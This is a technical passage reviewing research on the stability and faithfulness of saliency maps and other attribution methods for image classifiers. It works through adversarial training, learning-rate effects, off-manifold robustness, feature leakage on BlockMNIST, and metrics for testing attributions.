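These differences probably don't come from the filter. According to the appendix, the Gaussian's width depends on the image size and is more than 4 pixels even for Fashion-MNIST. A Gaussian that wide is nearly flat within a 3-by-3 window, so it should behave like a plain average. But the researchers also trained models with a plain average, and the results differed from the Gaussian results by as much as the effects they attribute to smoothing. On Fashion-MNIST, Integrated Gradients scored 10.18 with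 the plain average, 8.56 with the Gaussian, and 9.19 with no filter. If the appendix describes the filter correctly, much of this variation is probably due to chance differences between training runs. The paper gives only one value per model, so readers can't check this.

### Does adversarial training really make maps less stable?

*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* presents the worse relative output stability as a hidden cost of adversarial training: explanations may change although the output hardly does. But the measure itself may produce this result. For an attribution $\phi$ and logits $z$, it is

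$$\max_{x'}\;\frac{\left\|\dfrac{\phi(x)-\phi(x')}{\phi(x)}\right\|}{\max\big(\|z(x)-z(x')\|,\;\epsilon_{\min}\big)},$$

where $x'$ ranges over nearby inputs with the same predicted class and $\epsilon_{\min}$ prevents division by zero.

The score divides the relative change in the attribution map by the change in the logits, which adversarial training is designed to make small. Dividing all of a network's logits by 2 halves the change in the logits but leaves the relative change in the map the same, so the score doubles even though the maps are exactly as stable as before.

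A small reduction in how much the logits change would be enough to explain the results. On Fashion-MNIST, the whole rise from 11.03 to 13.12 would follow if the adversarially trained model's logits changed 16% less and its maps changed by the same relative amount as before. On CIFAR-10 a reduction of 9% would be enough, and on Imagenette 5%. If adversarial training reduced the change in the logits by more than these amounts, which seems likely at least on the first two datasets, the relative change in the maps fell.

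Sparsity also biases the numerator. The formula divides the change in each pixel's attribution by its original value, so small changes in attributions near zero can dominate the result. If a map changes from $(1, 1)$ to $(1.1, 1.1)$, the numerator is 0.14. If a sparser map changes by the same amounts, from $(2, 0.01)$ to $(2.1, 0.11)$, the numerator is 10. A model with a higher Gini index could therefore score worse even if the attributions of its important pixels did not change.

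The paper doesn't rule out either explanation, because it doesn't report the changes in the maps and the logits separately. The trade-off therefore holds only for the ratio. The experiment doesn't establish that adversarial training makes the maps themselves less stable, and in the paper's noise test, the maps of the adversarially trained models changed less.

### A study with 65 people

The researchers also asked 65 graduate students with at least a year of experience in computer vision to rate saliency maps. Each student saw maps from the three models for ten Fashion-MNIST images and ten CIFAR-10 images, without knowing which model had produced which map. The students rated on a five-point scale whether each map gave enough information to understand the decision, and whether it led them to trust the classification.

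| Rating | Standard | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough information | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Trust | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |

When the students compared the maps side by side, 58% found the smoothed model's map the easiest to understand, 27% chose the adversarially trained model's, and 15% chose the standard model's. Smoothing raised the trust rating by 0.06, a negligible amount on this scale.

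Judging by the maps, the students trusted the two less accurate models more than the standard model, even though those two misclassify about 19% of CIFAR-10 test images and the standard model misclassifies 9%. A clean map apparently persuades people whether or not the classification is correct. The ratings show that people prefer maps with less speckle, but nobody in the study had to use a map to predict what a model would do or to catch a mistake.

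### Larger learning rates

All the methods so far add something to training. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) argue in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* that a larger learning rate, the size of the steps that training takes, can have a similar effect without adding anything.

A large learning rate prevents training from settling where the loss is sharply curved. For a single weight $\theta$ with loss $\tfrac12 c\theta^2$, where $c$ is the curvature, a step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes $\theta$ to $(1 - \eta c)\theta$. The new value is closer to the minimum only if $c < 2/\eta$. With $\eta = 0.1$, training can't settle at a minimum with curvature above 20, and with $\eta = 0.01$ the limit is 200. For stochastic gradient descent on a whole network, Mehrpanah and colleagues cite a theorem that limits the total curvature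 over all the weights to $2/\eta$ under certain conditions.

That limit concerns changes to the weights, whereas attributions depend on changes to the input. The first layer of the network connects the two. It computes $Wx$. Let $g$ be the gradient of a score $z$ with respect to $Wx$. The gradient with respect to the weights has length $\|g\|\,\|x\|$, while the gradient with respect to the input is $W^\top g$, which is no longer than $\|W\|\,\|g\|$. Therefore

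$$\|\nabla_x z\| \le \frac{\|W\|}{\|x\|}\,\|\nabla_W z\|.$$

If small changes to the first-layer weights hardly affect the score, small changes to the input hardly affect it either, provided the weights are not too large. The full result includes a similar term for every layer.

Mehrpanah and colleagues conclude that a larger learning rate reduces, on average, the leading eigenvalue of the input Hessian. They assume that training is stable and close to convergence, that the loss is twice differentiable, and that the factor linking weight curvature to input curvature does not weaken as the learning rate rises. They checked the last assumption on a three-layer network for MNIST.

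Even with these assumptions, the proof is incomplete because it compares upper limits. Suppose the linking factor is 1, so the limit on input curvature is 200 at the smaller learning rate and 20 at the larger one. The actual values could be 10 and 15. The gap between limit and value would shrink from 190 to 5, as the proof requires, but the curvature would rise.

The proof also drops the part of the Hessian that matters most for attributions. With two classes, the full Hessian of the loss for the predicted class is

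$$p(1-p)\,\nabla f\,\nabla f^\top - (1-p)\,\nabla^2 f.$$

Mehrpanah and colleagues neglect the second term on the grounds that $p$ is close to 1, but then the factor $1 - p$ makes the first term just as small. With two classes, the first term changes the gradient only along $\nabla f$, which affects the brightness of the map but not its pattern, so only the second term can alter the relative importance of the features. With more classes, the first term can alter it too, by changing the weights on the rival classes. Smooth Surface Regularization also leaves out the second term.

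### How the learning rate compares with the other methods

The case for larger learning rates therefore depends on the experiments. Mehrpanah and colleagues trained ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16 from scratch on Imagenette, stopping when the training loss reached a set level. They then attacked the gradient of the log-probability and measured sensitivity as the distance between the original and altered gradient maps, each scaled to length one. A distance of 0.61 corresponds to an angle of about 36 degrees, and 0.10 to about 6 degrees.

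| Training | Accuracy, ResNet-50 | Sensitivity, ResNet-50 | Accuracy, ViT-B/16 | Sensitivity, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 |
| Larger learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 73% | 0.07 |
| Explicit penalty | 84% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.08 |
| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 | 68% | 0.08 |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 79% | 0.30 | 66% | 0.10 |

Sharpness-aware minimisation is like adversarial training, but it applies the worst-case change to the weights instead of the image. The explicit penalty is on the squared length of the input gradient, although Mehrpanah and colleagues call it curvature regularisation. This penalty made training about four times slower. Adversarial training and sharpness-aware minimisation each need an extra forward and backward pass per step, while a larger learning rate adds no computation.

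Mehrpanah and colleagues trained the vision transformer with a large learning rate, except in the last layer, where they used a rate ten times smaller. That layer receives feature vectors with large norms, and the curvature of the loss with respect to its weights grows with the square of the norm, so the large rate makes training diverge.

On ResNet-50, the larger learning rate did as well as the explicit penalty with a quarter of the compute. ViT-B/16 had little room for improvement, since even the standard model's maps turned by only about 6 degrees. The attack took only ten steps, so a more thorough one might find larger changes in all of these networks.

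The standard models are a weak baseline, however. Mehrpanah and colleagues trained them at a low learning rate because several of the other methods fail to train at a high one, and they tuned those methods at the same low rate. The higher rate improved accuracy by six points on both architectures, so a developer tuning only for accuracy would probably have chosen it, and many ordinary networks may already have the more stable maps that come with it. The experiment does show that two networks with the same architecture and data can differ sixfold in the stability of their maps because of the learning rate, which papers on attribution rarely discuss.

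The gains were smaller for random noise. The sensitivity of ResNet-50's saliency maps fell from 0.23 to 0.15, but the sensitivity of its Grad-CAM maps rose from 0.01 to 0.05.

Adversarial training did not reduce accuracy here, but in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* it lowered accuracy by 25 points on the same dataset. The two groups used different networks, perturbations and stopping rules, so the effect on accuracy evidently depends heavily on the details of training.

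Mehrpanah and colleagues also replaced the ReLUs in the trained ResNet-50 with softplus. The maps became almost perfectly stable, with a sensitivity of 0.00, but accuracy fell to 10%, which is chance level. When the softplus version is used only to compute explanations, users don't see this loss, because the original network still makes the predictions. But the stable maps then explain a function that classifies no better than chance. Training with softplus from the start gave a sensitivity of 0.10 and an accuracy of 75%.

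### Why the gain often stops at attention maps

Many people explain transformers with attention maps instead of gradients. An attention map shows how much weight the model gives each position in the image when it combines information. A softmax produces these weights, so they are positive and add up to one.

Mehrpanah and colleagues argue that the stability of such a map depends on its entropy, which measures how evenly the weights are spread. If the weights must always be nearly equal, no attack can change them much, but if nearly all the weight can be on one position, an attack may be able to move it to another.

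A larger learning rate tends to enlarge the weights that compute the attention scores, which makes the scores larger and concentrates attention on fewer positions. Suppose two positions have scores of 0.1 and 0, and a small change to the image swaps them. The attention weights barely change, from 0.52 and 0.48 to 0.48 and 0.52. If training has made all scores 30 times larger, the same swap changes the attention weights from 0.95 and 0.05 to 0.05 and 0.95.

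In ViT-B/16, the average entropy of the attention layers fell from about 5.3, nearly the maximum for 197 positions, at the lowest learning rate to between 4.0 and 4.9 at the highest. An entropy of 4.0 is equivalent to attention spread evenly over 55 positions. Mehrpanah and colleagues found that attention maps further from uniform were easier to manipulate. The high learning rate that stabilised the gradient could therefore make the same model's attention map less stable.

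This tendency does not always hold. By the theorem behind it, a lower minimum entropy permits larger changes but doesn't guarantee that an attack can produce them. In the softmax attention examples, the heatmap for the model with the larger learning rate changed less under attack than the heatmap for the standard model.

To test whether the softmax is responsible, Mehrpanah and colleagues replaced it with a form of attention whose weights don't have to add up to one. A larger learning rate then made the attention maps more stable as well when the activation function was GELU, but results varied with other activation functions, so removing the softmax isn't enough by itself. They offer this as a test of their explanation, not a finished remedy, because a developer who changes the attention mechanism has to train the transformer from scratch instead of reusing pretrained weights.

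## Whether smoother gradients show the features that decide the class

A gradient can be stable and describe its classifier correctly, yet point in a direction in which real inputs never vary. Suppose every real input has $x_2 = 0$ and the score is $f = x_1 + 50x_2$. The gradient is $(1, 50)$ everywhere, so feature 2 looks fifty times as important as feature 1, even though feature 1 alone decides the class of every real input.

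This score is linear, so smoothing would not change its gradient. The nearest boundary point to $(1, 0)$ is 0.02 away, almost straight down the $x_2$ axis, but a real input would have to move a distance of 1 to change class.

Feature 2 is always zero in real inputs, so the training data don't determine its weight. Every score $x_1 + c\,x_2$ gives the same outputs on these inputs, and gradient descent never updates $c$, so $c$ keeps its random starting value. A penalty on the length of the gradient would shrink $c$ to zero without changing those outputs. Something similar may explain why robust training produces cleaner maps.

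### Gradients that resemble the image

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, set out to explain an observation by Tsipras and colleagues. The saliency maps of adversarially trained classifiers tend to show structures from the input image, while those of ordinary classifiers barely relate to it. Etmann and colleagues measure the resemblance by the alignment between gradient and input,

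$$\alpha(x) = \frac{|x\cdot\nabla f(x)|}{\|\nabla f(x)\|},$$

which is the length of the input times the absolute cosine of the angle between the two vectors.

For a linear score with no offset, the alignment equals the input's distance to the decision boundary. Moving the boundary away from an input therefore turns the gradient toward that input. At $(1, 0)$, both the alignment and the distance are 0.02 for the score $x_1 + 50x_2$ and 1 for the score $x_1$.

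An offset breaks the equality. For $f = 3x_1 + x_2 - 4$ at $(2, 1)$, the alignment is 2.21 but the distance is 0.95. In a ReLU network, the biases act as the offset. Etmann and colleagues prove that the score equals $x\cdot\nabla f(x) + \beta$, where $\beta$ is the contribution of the biases. If the network stayed linear as far as the boundary, the distance to it would be at most

$$\alpha(x) + \frac{|\beta|}{\|\nabla f(x)\|}.$$

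A distant boundary therefore guarantees high alignment only if the bias term is small. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) derives a related limit of $\|x\| + \lambda$, where $\lambda$ is an upper bound on the bias term. A network can reach that limit only where its gradient is parallel to the input.

To test the connection, Etmann and colleagues trained 16 networks on MNIST and seven versions of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, penalising the loss gradient at different strengths. Across the ImageNet models, median alignment rose with the median distance to the boundary. Across the MNIST networks, it rose and then levelled off. But within any one ImageNet model, they saw no correlation between an image's alignment and its distance from the boundary.

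Even the ImageNet medians don't show that the gradient came to look like the image. Before taking the absolute value, the median of $x\cdot\nabla z/\|\nabla z\|$, where $z$ is the predicted class's logit, was about zero, so the gradient pointed away from the image about as often as toward it. Alignment also depends on how the pixels are encoded, and it doesn't separate the object from its surroundings. For example, a gradient proportional to the whole photograph has the highest possible alignment, even if only the dog in it matters.

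The visual resemblance also appears in newer networks. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, found it in ImageNet classifiers based on the Swin Transformer, a type of vision transformer. It appeared both after adversarial training and after training that only penalised the gradient's length on unaltered images. Accuracy under attack was 51.6% with the penalty, 56.1% with adversarial training and 0% with ordinary training. The penalty depended on smooth activation functions, working on a ResNet-50 with GELU but failing on the same network with ReLU.

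They also trained a network so that its gradient concentrated on the edges in the image, without penalising the gradient's length, and this made the network significantly more robust. But backgrounds have edges too, so a map can look like the photograph without showing which edges decided the class.

### Off-manifold robustness

In the example, feature 2 is irrelevant because no real input varies in that direction. Comparing the gradient with a single image does not reveal this. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) compares the gradient with the directions in which the data vary. The paper assumes that real images lie on a data manifold, a surface with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. At an image $x$, let $P$ be the matrix that keeps the part of a vector along this surface, and $P^\perp$ the matrix that keeps the perpendicular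 part.

Off-manifold robustness compares the effect of perpendicular noise with the effect of all the noise:

$$\rho_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x + P^\perp u) - f(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u) - f(x))^2\big]}, \qquad u \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

On-manifold gradient alignment is the share of the squared gradient that lies off the surface:

$$\rho_2 = \frac{\|P^\perp\nabla f(x)\|^2}{\|\nabla f(x)\|^2}.$$

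For both ratios, a value near zero is good. They are equal when the noise $u$ is vanishingly small, because the score then changes by $\nabla f\cdot u$. The average square of that change is $\sigma^2\|\nabla f\|^2$ for all the noise and $\sigma^2\|P^\perp\nabla f\|^2$ for its perpendicular part, so $\sigma^2$ cancels in the ratio. For $f = x_1 + 50x_2$, both ratios are $2500/2501$.

This equality holds for any differentiable score with a nonzero gradient, so it can't explain why robust models do well on either ratio. The equality can also fail for larger noise. For example, with the same data, the score $x_1 + 0.01\sin(1000x_2)$ has gradient $(1, 10)$ at $(1, 0)$, so $\rho_2 = 0.99$. But with a noise width of 0.1, $\rho_1$ is 0.005, because the sine term can change the score by no more than 0.01. Realistic noise off the data barely changes this score, yet the gradient points almost entirely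 off the data. The two ratios stay close if the gradient hardly changes over the width of the noise.

Srinivas and colleagues argue that robust training lowers both ratios because a penalty on the squared gradient splits into two parts,

$$\|\nabla f\|^2 = \|P\nabla f\|^2 + \|P^\perp\nabla f\|^2.$$

Shrinking the first part makes it harder to separate the classes, while shrinking the second does not hurt performance on the training data. The paper has no rigorous proof for deep networks, as its authors acknowledge.

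Their experiments used ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 to increasing levels of robustness. They estimated the surface with an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image to 128 numbers and reconstructs it. They moved images a fixed distance either along the surface or perpendicular to it. In ordinary networks, perpendicular moves changed the output more. Stronger robust training steadily reduced the effect of perpendicular moves, while the effect of moves along the surface at first stayed about the same.

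A network can pass this test even if its gradient points mostly off the data, because only 128 of the 3,072 directions run along the estimated surface. If small random moves along the surface have the same effect as perpendicular moves of equal length, 96% of the squared gradient is still perpendicular to the surface. Moves along the surface must have 4.8 times the effect of perpendicular ones to reduce that share to half.

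### What the best possible classifier would highlight

A Bayes-optimal classifier gives the true probability of each class for every input. Srinivas and colleagues claim that its gradient lies on the part of the data that distinguishes the classes. They divide the pixels of each image into a signal, which carries information about the class, and a distractor, which has the same distribution for every class. If cats and dogs appear against the same backgrounds, the background is the distractor.

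By Bayes' rule,

$$\nabla\log p(y \mid x) = \nabla\log p(x \mid y) - \sum_j p(j \mid x)\,\nabla\log p(x \mid j).$$

On the distractor pixels, $\nabla\log p(x \mid j)$ is the same for every class $j$. The probabilities $p(j \mid x)$ add up to one, so the two terms cancel and the gradient there is zero.

Real data alone don't determine this gradient. In the example, $x_1 + c\,x_2$ can be optimal on every real input for any value of $c$. Srinivas and colleagues therefore define the optimal classifier on data with added noise. If both classes have the same noise in feature 2, that feature carries no information about the class, so the optimal $c$ is zero. The theorem describes the best classifier for noisy inputs, whose gradient may differ from that of the best classifier for clean inputs.

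The signal may also include more than the object. If gazelles usually stand in grassland, the best classifier uses the grass, and a correct map highlights the grass too. Srinivas and colleagues concede that a dataset with many varied classes may have no distractor, in which case even the best classifier's gradient would highlight the whole image.

### Comparing gradients with a diffusion model

Nobody has a Bayes-optimal image classifier to compare with, so Srinivas and colleagues used a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove noise. If $D(x, \sigma)$ is the model's denoised version of $x$ at noise level $\sigma$, then $(D(x,\sigma) - x)/\sigma^2$ estimates the gradient of the images' log-density, which points toward more probable images. They compared this estimate with each classifier's gradient using LPIPS, which measures visual similarity from a neural network's activations.

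The similarity rose as robust training became stronger, then peaked and fell. They distinguish three regimes of robustness:

| Regime | Sensitivity to changes | Accuracy | Similarity to the log-density gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Higher off the data than along it | High | Low |
| Bayes-aligned | Lower off the data than along it | High | Highest |
| Excessive | Low in both directions | Falls sharply | Falls |

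On CIFAR-10, adversarial training, gradient penalties and training with noise all showed the same pattern. Adversarial training also gave a similar peak on ImageNet photographs shrunk to 64 pixels across. Making a model more robust therefore does not always improve its explanations.

A high similarity between a classifier's gradient and the log-density gradient doesn't show that the classifier's gradient highlights the features that decide the class. The log-density gradient includes the distractor, which a good classifier's gradient should leave out according to the theory, so a map can score well by highlighting the background. In their main CIFAR-10 comparison, Srinivas and colleagues also summed the logit gradients of all ten classes. This cancels the differences between the classes and leaves the shared part, which doesn't affect any decision. They report no qualitative difference when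 they used the predicted class's logit instead, but that logit also contains the shared part.

A smaller experiment gives more direct evidence because the researchers knew which pixels were irrelevant. Srinivas and colleagues placed the letter "A" above or below each MNIST digit and added noise to either the letter or the digit. A standard network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit, and the gap was much larger for a robust network.

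Other researchers have started to use robust gradients. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) cites the off-manifold account as its reason for using adversarially trained networks. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) uses a robust classifier's gradient to guide inputs toward a class, because a standard classifier's gradient can change arbitrarily without affecting accuracy.

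### Keeping the pixels with the largest gradients

In 2021, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested whether the pixels with the largest gradients carry the most information about the class. Their procedure, DiffROAR, works as follows:

1. Train a network and rank the pixels of each image by the absolute gradient of the predicted class's logit.
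2. Make two copies of the training and test sets. In one, keep only the top $k$% of each image's pixels. In the other, keep only the bottom $k$%. Set all other pixels to zero.
3. Train a new network with the same architecture on each copy and measure its test accuracy.
4. Subtract the accuracy with the bottom pixels from the accuracy with the top pixels.

A positive result means pixels with larger gradients are more informative, and a random ranking gives zero on average. The new networks are necessary because the original network's training data included no images with most of their pixels missing.

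| Network and data | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, SVHN (house numbers) | Positive | Positive, and 10 to 30 points higher at $k = 10$% |
| Fully connected, Fashion-MNIST | About the same as random for most $k$ | Positive |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | Negative for $k$ below 40% | Positive |
| ResNet-18, ten broad ImageNet classes | Negative for $k$ below 40% | Positive |

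For the standard ResNets, the pixels with the smallest gradients were thus more useful to a new network than those with the largest. Shah and colleagues also tested three other architectures on CIFAR-10. At $k = 20$%, the standard DenseNet-121 scored about −5 points, Inception-v3 about 2 and VGG11 about 1, while the adversarially trained versions scored about 15.

DiffROAR measures what a new network can learn from the pixels, which may differ from what the original network used. Shah and colleagues name this as its main limitation. If the original network relied on a fine pattern across neighbouring pixels, keeping only some of those pixels would destroy the pattern, and the gradient would score badly even though it had correctly identified the pixels the network used. The choice of pixels may also reveal the class by itself. If the top pixels trace the outline of a shoe, the new network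 can recognise the shoe from the positions of the missing pixels.

### Gradients on blocks that carry no information

To avoid these problems, Shah and colleagues built BlockMNIST, a dataset in which they knew the relevant pixels. Each image consists of two square blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains a fixed pattern of lines that is the same for both classes. The digit is equally likely to be at the top or the bottom.

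Standard and robust networks both reached 99.99% accuracy. Blanking out the uninformative block left almost every prediction unchanged. Yet the gradients of the standard networks highlighted both blocks, while those of the robust networks highlighted only the digit. The results were similar with other pairs of digits and with all ten digits.

When Shah and colleagues always put the digit at the top, the standard networks' gradients highlighted only the digit. They concluded that the gradient for one image also highlights places where informative features appear in other images, and they called this feature leakage. Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and three other attribution methods also showed feature leakage.

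One of those methods was occlusion, which covers a small patch of the image and records how the output changes. Occlusion doesn't use gradients, so the leakage doesn't come only from measuring the effect of very small changes to the input. Covering parts of the uninformative block evidently changed the network's output, although blanking out the whole block rarely changed the class.

### Why a standard network leaks features

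The theoretical account uses a simpler dataset with ten features. One of the first five, chosen at random, is 1 for the positive class or −1 for the negative class, and the other nine are zero. Shah and colleagues consider a ReLU network with one infinitely wide hidden layer. If gradient descent converges, it reaches a classifier with the largest possible margin between the classes. They prove that there is such a classifier whose gradient is equally large for each of the first five features and zero for the last five.

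The classifier in their proof depends only on the sum of the first five features. If only feature 3 equals 1, raising feature 1 would change the sum as much as raising feature 3. The gradient is therefore faithful to the model, but it shows where evidence could appear rather than where it did. Gradient times input would pick out feature 3 here, because the other features are zero. In BlockMNIST, the uninformative block contains bright lines, so multiplying by the input would not remove the leakage.

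Adversarial training makes the sum a poor way to classify, because an attack that can change every feature by 0.35 can lower the sum from 1 to −0.75. When Shah and colleagues trained a network against such attacks, its gradient highlighted only the active feature.

To explain this, they conjecture that each unit in the robust network responds to one feature, and only once that feature exceeds a threshold. A unit whose feature is below the threshold contributes nothing to the gradient. The proposed threshold of 1/3 is too low for this dataset. An attack of size 0.45, within the range they consider (close to 0.5), could lower the active feature to 0.55 and each of the other four to −0.45, which would flip the class. A threshold of 0.5 would withstand that attack and give the same gradient on clean inputs.

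On this account, the robust network's map is cleaner because that network detects one large feature, while the standard network adds up five. The robust map would therefore be wrong as an explanation of the standard network.

### Real dependence or behaviour off the data?

A noisy gradient might mean that the network uses fine patterns that people don't notice. A neater map from a robust network would then explain only the robust network. The noise might instead come from arbitrary behaviour away from the data, like the weight of 50 on a feature that is always zero, in which case it wouldn't affect any real decision.

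A 2019 experiment by Ilyas and colleagues provides the best evidence for real dependence. They changed training images slightly so that a standard network assigned them to another class, then relabelled them as that class. To a person, almost all the labels looked wrong. A new network trained only on these images still classified ordinary test images far better than chance, so the small changes must have contained patterns that also occur in real images and predict their class. But the experiment doesn't show that everything in the gradient is such a pattern.

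There is also evidence that networks behave arbitrarily away from the data. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) started from random noise images and followed the gradient until a network was more than 90% confident of a chosen class. For a CIFAR-10 network with 94.8% accuracy, the resulting images varied in effectively about 3,060 of 3,072 dimensions, while real images of a class varied in about 10. An ImageNet ResNet-50 and CLIP, a model that matches images with text, showed a similar gap. Across 18 networks, those whose generated images varied in fewer dimensions were more robust, but even the most robust network's images varied in far more dimensions than real images do.

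The figure of 3,060 dimensions is partly a product of the method, because random noise already varies in every dimension. The result shows that the network would classify images close to almost any noise image with high confidence, which training did nothing to discourage. It is less informative about the gradient at a real photograph.

The arbitrary part could be left over from the random initial weights, as $c$ is in the example. Shah and colleagues found no correlation between gradients before and after training on four datasets, and concluded that initialisation plays little role. But their test can't rule out this explanation. The input gradient of a deep network is a combination of the first layer's weights, and the later layers determine how they are combined. Even if the first layer kept its random weights in every direction off the data, training the later layers would change the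 combination, which could remove the correlation.

A neater map from another network can sometimes provide information about the original one. In Srinivas and Fleuret's pixel-replacement test, the gradients of regularised networks showed which pixels the standard network could do without better than its own gradients did. But replacing pixels is a large change, and the standard network's own gradient may still be the better guide to small ones. The two kinds of network also make different decisions. The Swin Transformer with a gradient penalty had an accuracy of 77.8%, compared with 84.2% for the one without, so they must disagree on at least 6% of the test images.

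BlockMNIST doesn't fit either explanation neatly. The gradient on the uninformative block isn't arbitrary, because it reflects that the network learned to detect digits in both places. But it isn't a fine pattern in the image either, and it has almost no effect on which class the network predicts for real images.

A more direct test would split a network's gradient into a part along the data and a part off it, then check how well each predicts the change in score between similar real images. In the example, the part along the data, $(1, 0)$, predicts every such change exactly, and the part off the data, $(0, 50)$, contributes nothing. For photographs, the result would depend on how well the autoencoder captured the directions in which they vary. If it blurred fine texture, the test would assign the network's real dependence on texture to the part off the data.

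A classifier's behaviour away from the data matters when it may receive inputs unlike the data. At $(1, 0)$, a faulty sensor or an attacker can change the class by lowering feature 2 by slightly more than 0.02, and the gradient $(1, 50)$ correctly reflects this sensitivity. But the same gradient is the wrong explanation for why the classifier accepted an ordinary input.

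## How to test whether an attribution can be trusted

Researchers have proposed many tests for attributions, and the tests often disagree. Sarpong and Commey report that the method ranked highest by one metric is often ranked lowest by another. The tests can disagree because some measure how smooth the score is, some measure how stable the map is, and others measure whether the map describes what the model uses.

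### Is the score smooth around this input?

The linearity error of a step $e$ is the gap between the actual score after the step and the score that the gradient predicts:

$$\big|f(x + e) - f(x) - e\cdot\nabla f(x)\big|.$$

One can measure the linear approximation's error by computing the gradient once, drawing many steps of a chosen length, evaluating the score after each, and keeping the largest error. This error is in the same units as the score $f(x)$. If it is as large as $f(x)$, the approximation can put an input on the wrong side of the decision boundary.

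The cosine between the gradients at two neighbouring inputs,

$$\frac{\nabla f(x)\cdot\nabla f(x+e)}{\|\nabla f(x)\|\,\|\nabla f(x+e)\|},$$

shows whether the relative importance of the features changes. It needs a backward pass for each neighbour. The two measures can disagree. If the score is an increasing function of $w^\top x$, the gradient may change a lot in length, which causes a large linearity error, but its direction never changes and the cosine stays at 1.

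Power iteration finds the leading eigenvalue of the input Hessian $H$, the fastest rate at which the gradient changes, without computing the whole matrix:

1. Start with a random vector $v$ of length one.
2. Compute $Hv$ by differentiating the number $\nabla f(x)\cdot v$ with respect to the input, with $v$ held fixed.
3. Scale the result to length one, use it as the new $v$, and repeat until $v\cdot Hv$ settles.

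Each round multiplies the part of $v$ along each eigenvector by that eigenvector's eigenvalue, so the part along the eigenvector with the largest absolute eigenvalue comes to dominate.

In a ReLU network this procedure fails at the first step, because $H$ is zero at almost every input, however close the next kink is. A finite difference can replace it:

$$Hv \approx \frac{\nabla f(x + hv) - \nabla f(x - hv)}{2h}.$$

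The step $h$ has to be long enough to reach other regions, and the curvature estimate depends on its length. For the kinked classifier $f = x_1 + 2 - 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - 1)$ at $(0, 0.9)$, with $v$ pointing straight up, the estimated curvature is 0 for $h = 0.05$, −10 for $h = 0.2$ and −4 for $h = 0.5$. A curvature estimate for a ReLU network therefore means little unless the tester also reports $h$.

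The gradients at neighbouring inputs also give an estimate of the gradient Lipschitz constant, $\hat L$, which is the largest ratio of gradient change to distance moved. The ratio $\hat L r/\|\nabla f(x)\|$, where $r$ is the distance to the nearest known boundary point, determines an estimated upper limit on the angle between the saliency map and the boundary normal. If this ratio is 1 or more, it gives no limit.

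The table shows these tests at $(0, 0.9)$, where the score is 2 and the nearest boundary point is 0.58 away. The first two rows use the worst step of the given length, which is straight up. The last row uses the step to that nearest boundary point.

| Length of step | Linearity error | Cosine | $\hat L$ | $\hat L r/\lVert\nabla f\rVert$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.24 | 20 | 11.6 |
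| 0.58 | 1.86 | 0.24 | 6.9 | 4 |

At the boundary point, the gradient predicts a score of 1.86, but the actual score is zero. At a radius of 0.05, every test result is perfect even though the saliency map is 76 degrees away from the boundary normal. A test at too small a radius can therefore pass an attribution that does not capture the boundary.

A test that reaches the decision boundary can also distinguish between inputs with identical attribution maps. At $(-1.5, 0)$, the same map does point to the nearest boundary, which is 0.5 away, and the linearity error is zero in every direction up to that distance.

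### What random steps can miss

The largest error in a sample is only a lower bound on the worst-case error. With two features, sampling can easily get close to the worst case, because a third of all steps of length 0.2 from $(0, 0.9)$ cross the kink.

Suppose an image has 150,000 colour values and the model has a single kink 0.1 away from it. A random step of length 0.2 typically moves the image only 0.0005 toward or away from the kink, so no realistic number of random steps would cross it. A random step would have to be about 39 long to typically move the image 0.1 in that direction. Power iteration has the same problem when it starts from a random vector and uses finite differences in place of the Hessian.

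A better test uses gradient ascent to search for the step with the largest error, and always includes the step to the nearest boundary point that an attack finds. A large error proves that the score is not locally linear, but a small one does not prove that it is, because these searches can also miss the worst case.

Even a perfectly linear score can give a misleading attribution map. The score $x_1 + 50x_2$ passes all of these tests at every radius, but if feature 2 is zero in all real inputs, it has no effect on their scores.

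### Is the attribution stable?

Maximum sensitivity, which Yeh and colleagues proposed, is the largest change in an attribution $\phi$ within a radius $r$:

$$\max_{\|x' - x\|\le r}\|\phi(x') - \phi(x)\|.$$

For the saliency map at $(0, 0.9)$, this quantity is 0 up to a radius of 0.1 and 4 at larger radii. Multiplying all the logits by 10 also multiplies this quantity by 10, so a comparison between models should first scale the maps to length one.

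An attribution map that is the same for every input has a maximum sensitivity of zero, whatever the model. Low maximum sensitivity therefore doesn't show that the map describes the model. Neither does a low expected frequency, which only means that the map has little speckle.

This also matters for methods in use. *Playing the Network Backward* compared attribution methods on ViT-B/16 in 2026. The table gives maximum sensitivity on 200 ImageNet photographs, then localisation and pixel flipping on 565. Localisation measures how well an attribution agrees with an outline of the object. Pixel flipping measures the area under the score's curve as the highest-ranked 20% of pixels are replaced, so lower is better. The last three methods are versions of layer-wise relevance propagation.

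| Method | Maximum sensitivity | Localisation | Pixel flipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | 1.290 | 0.411 | 8.08 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.597 | 0.517 | 7.02 |
| AttnLRP | 0.456 | 0.644 | 6.43 |
| αβ-LRP | 0.166 | 0.509 | 6.97 |
| αβ-LRP, tuned for localisation | 0.729 | 0.711 | 7.48 |

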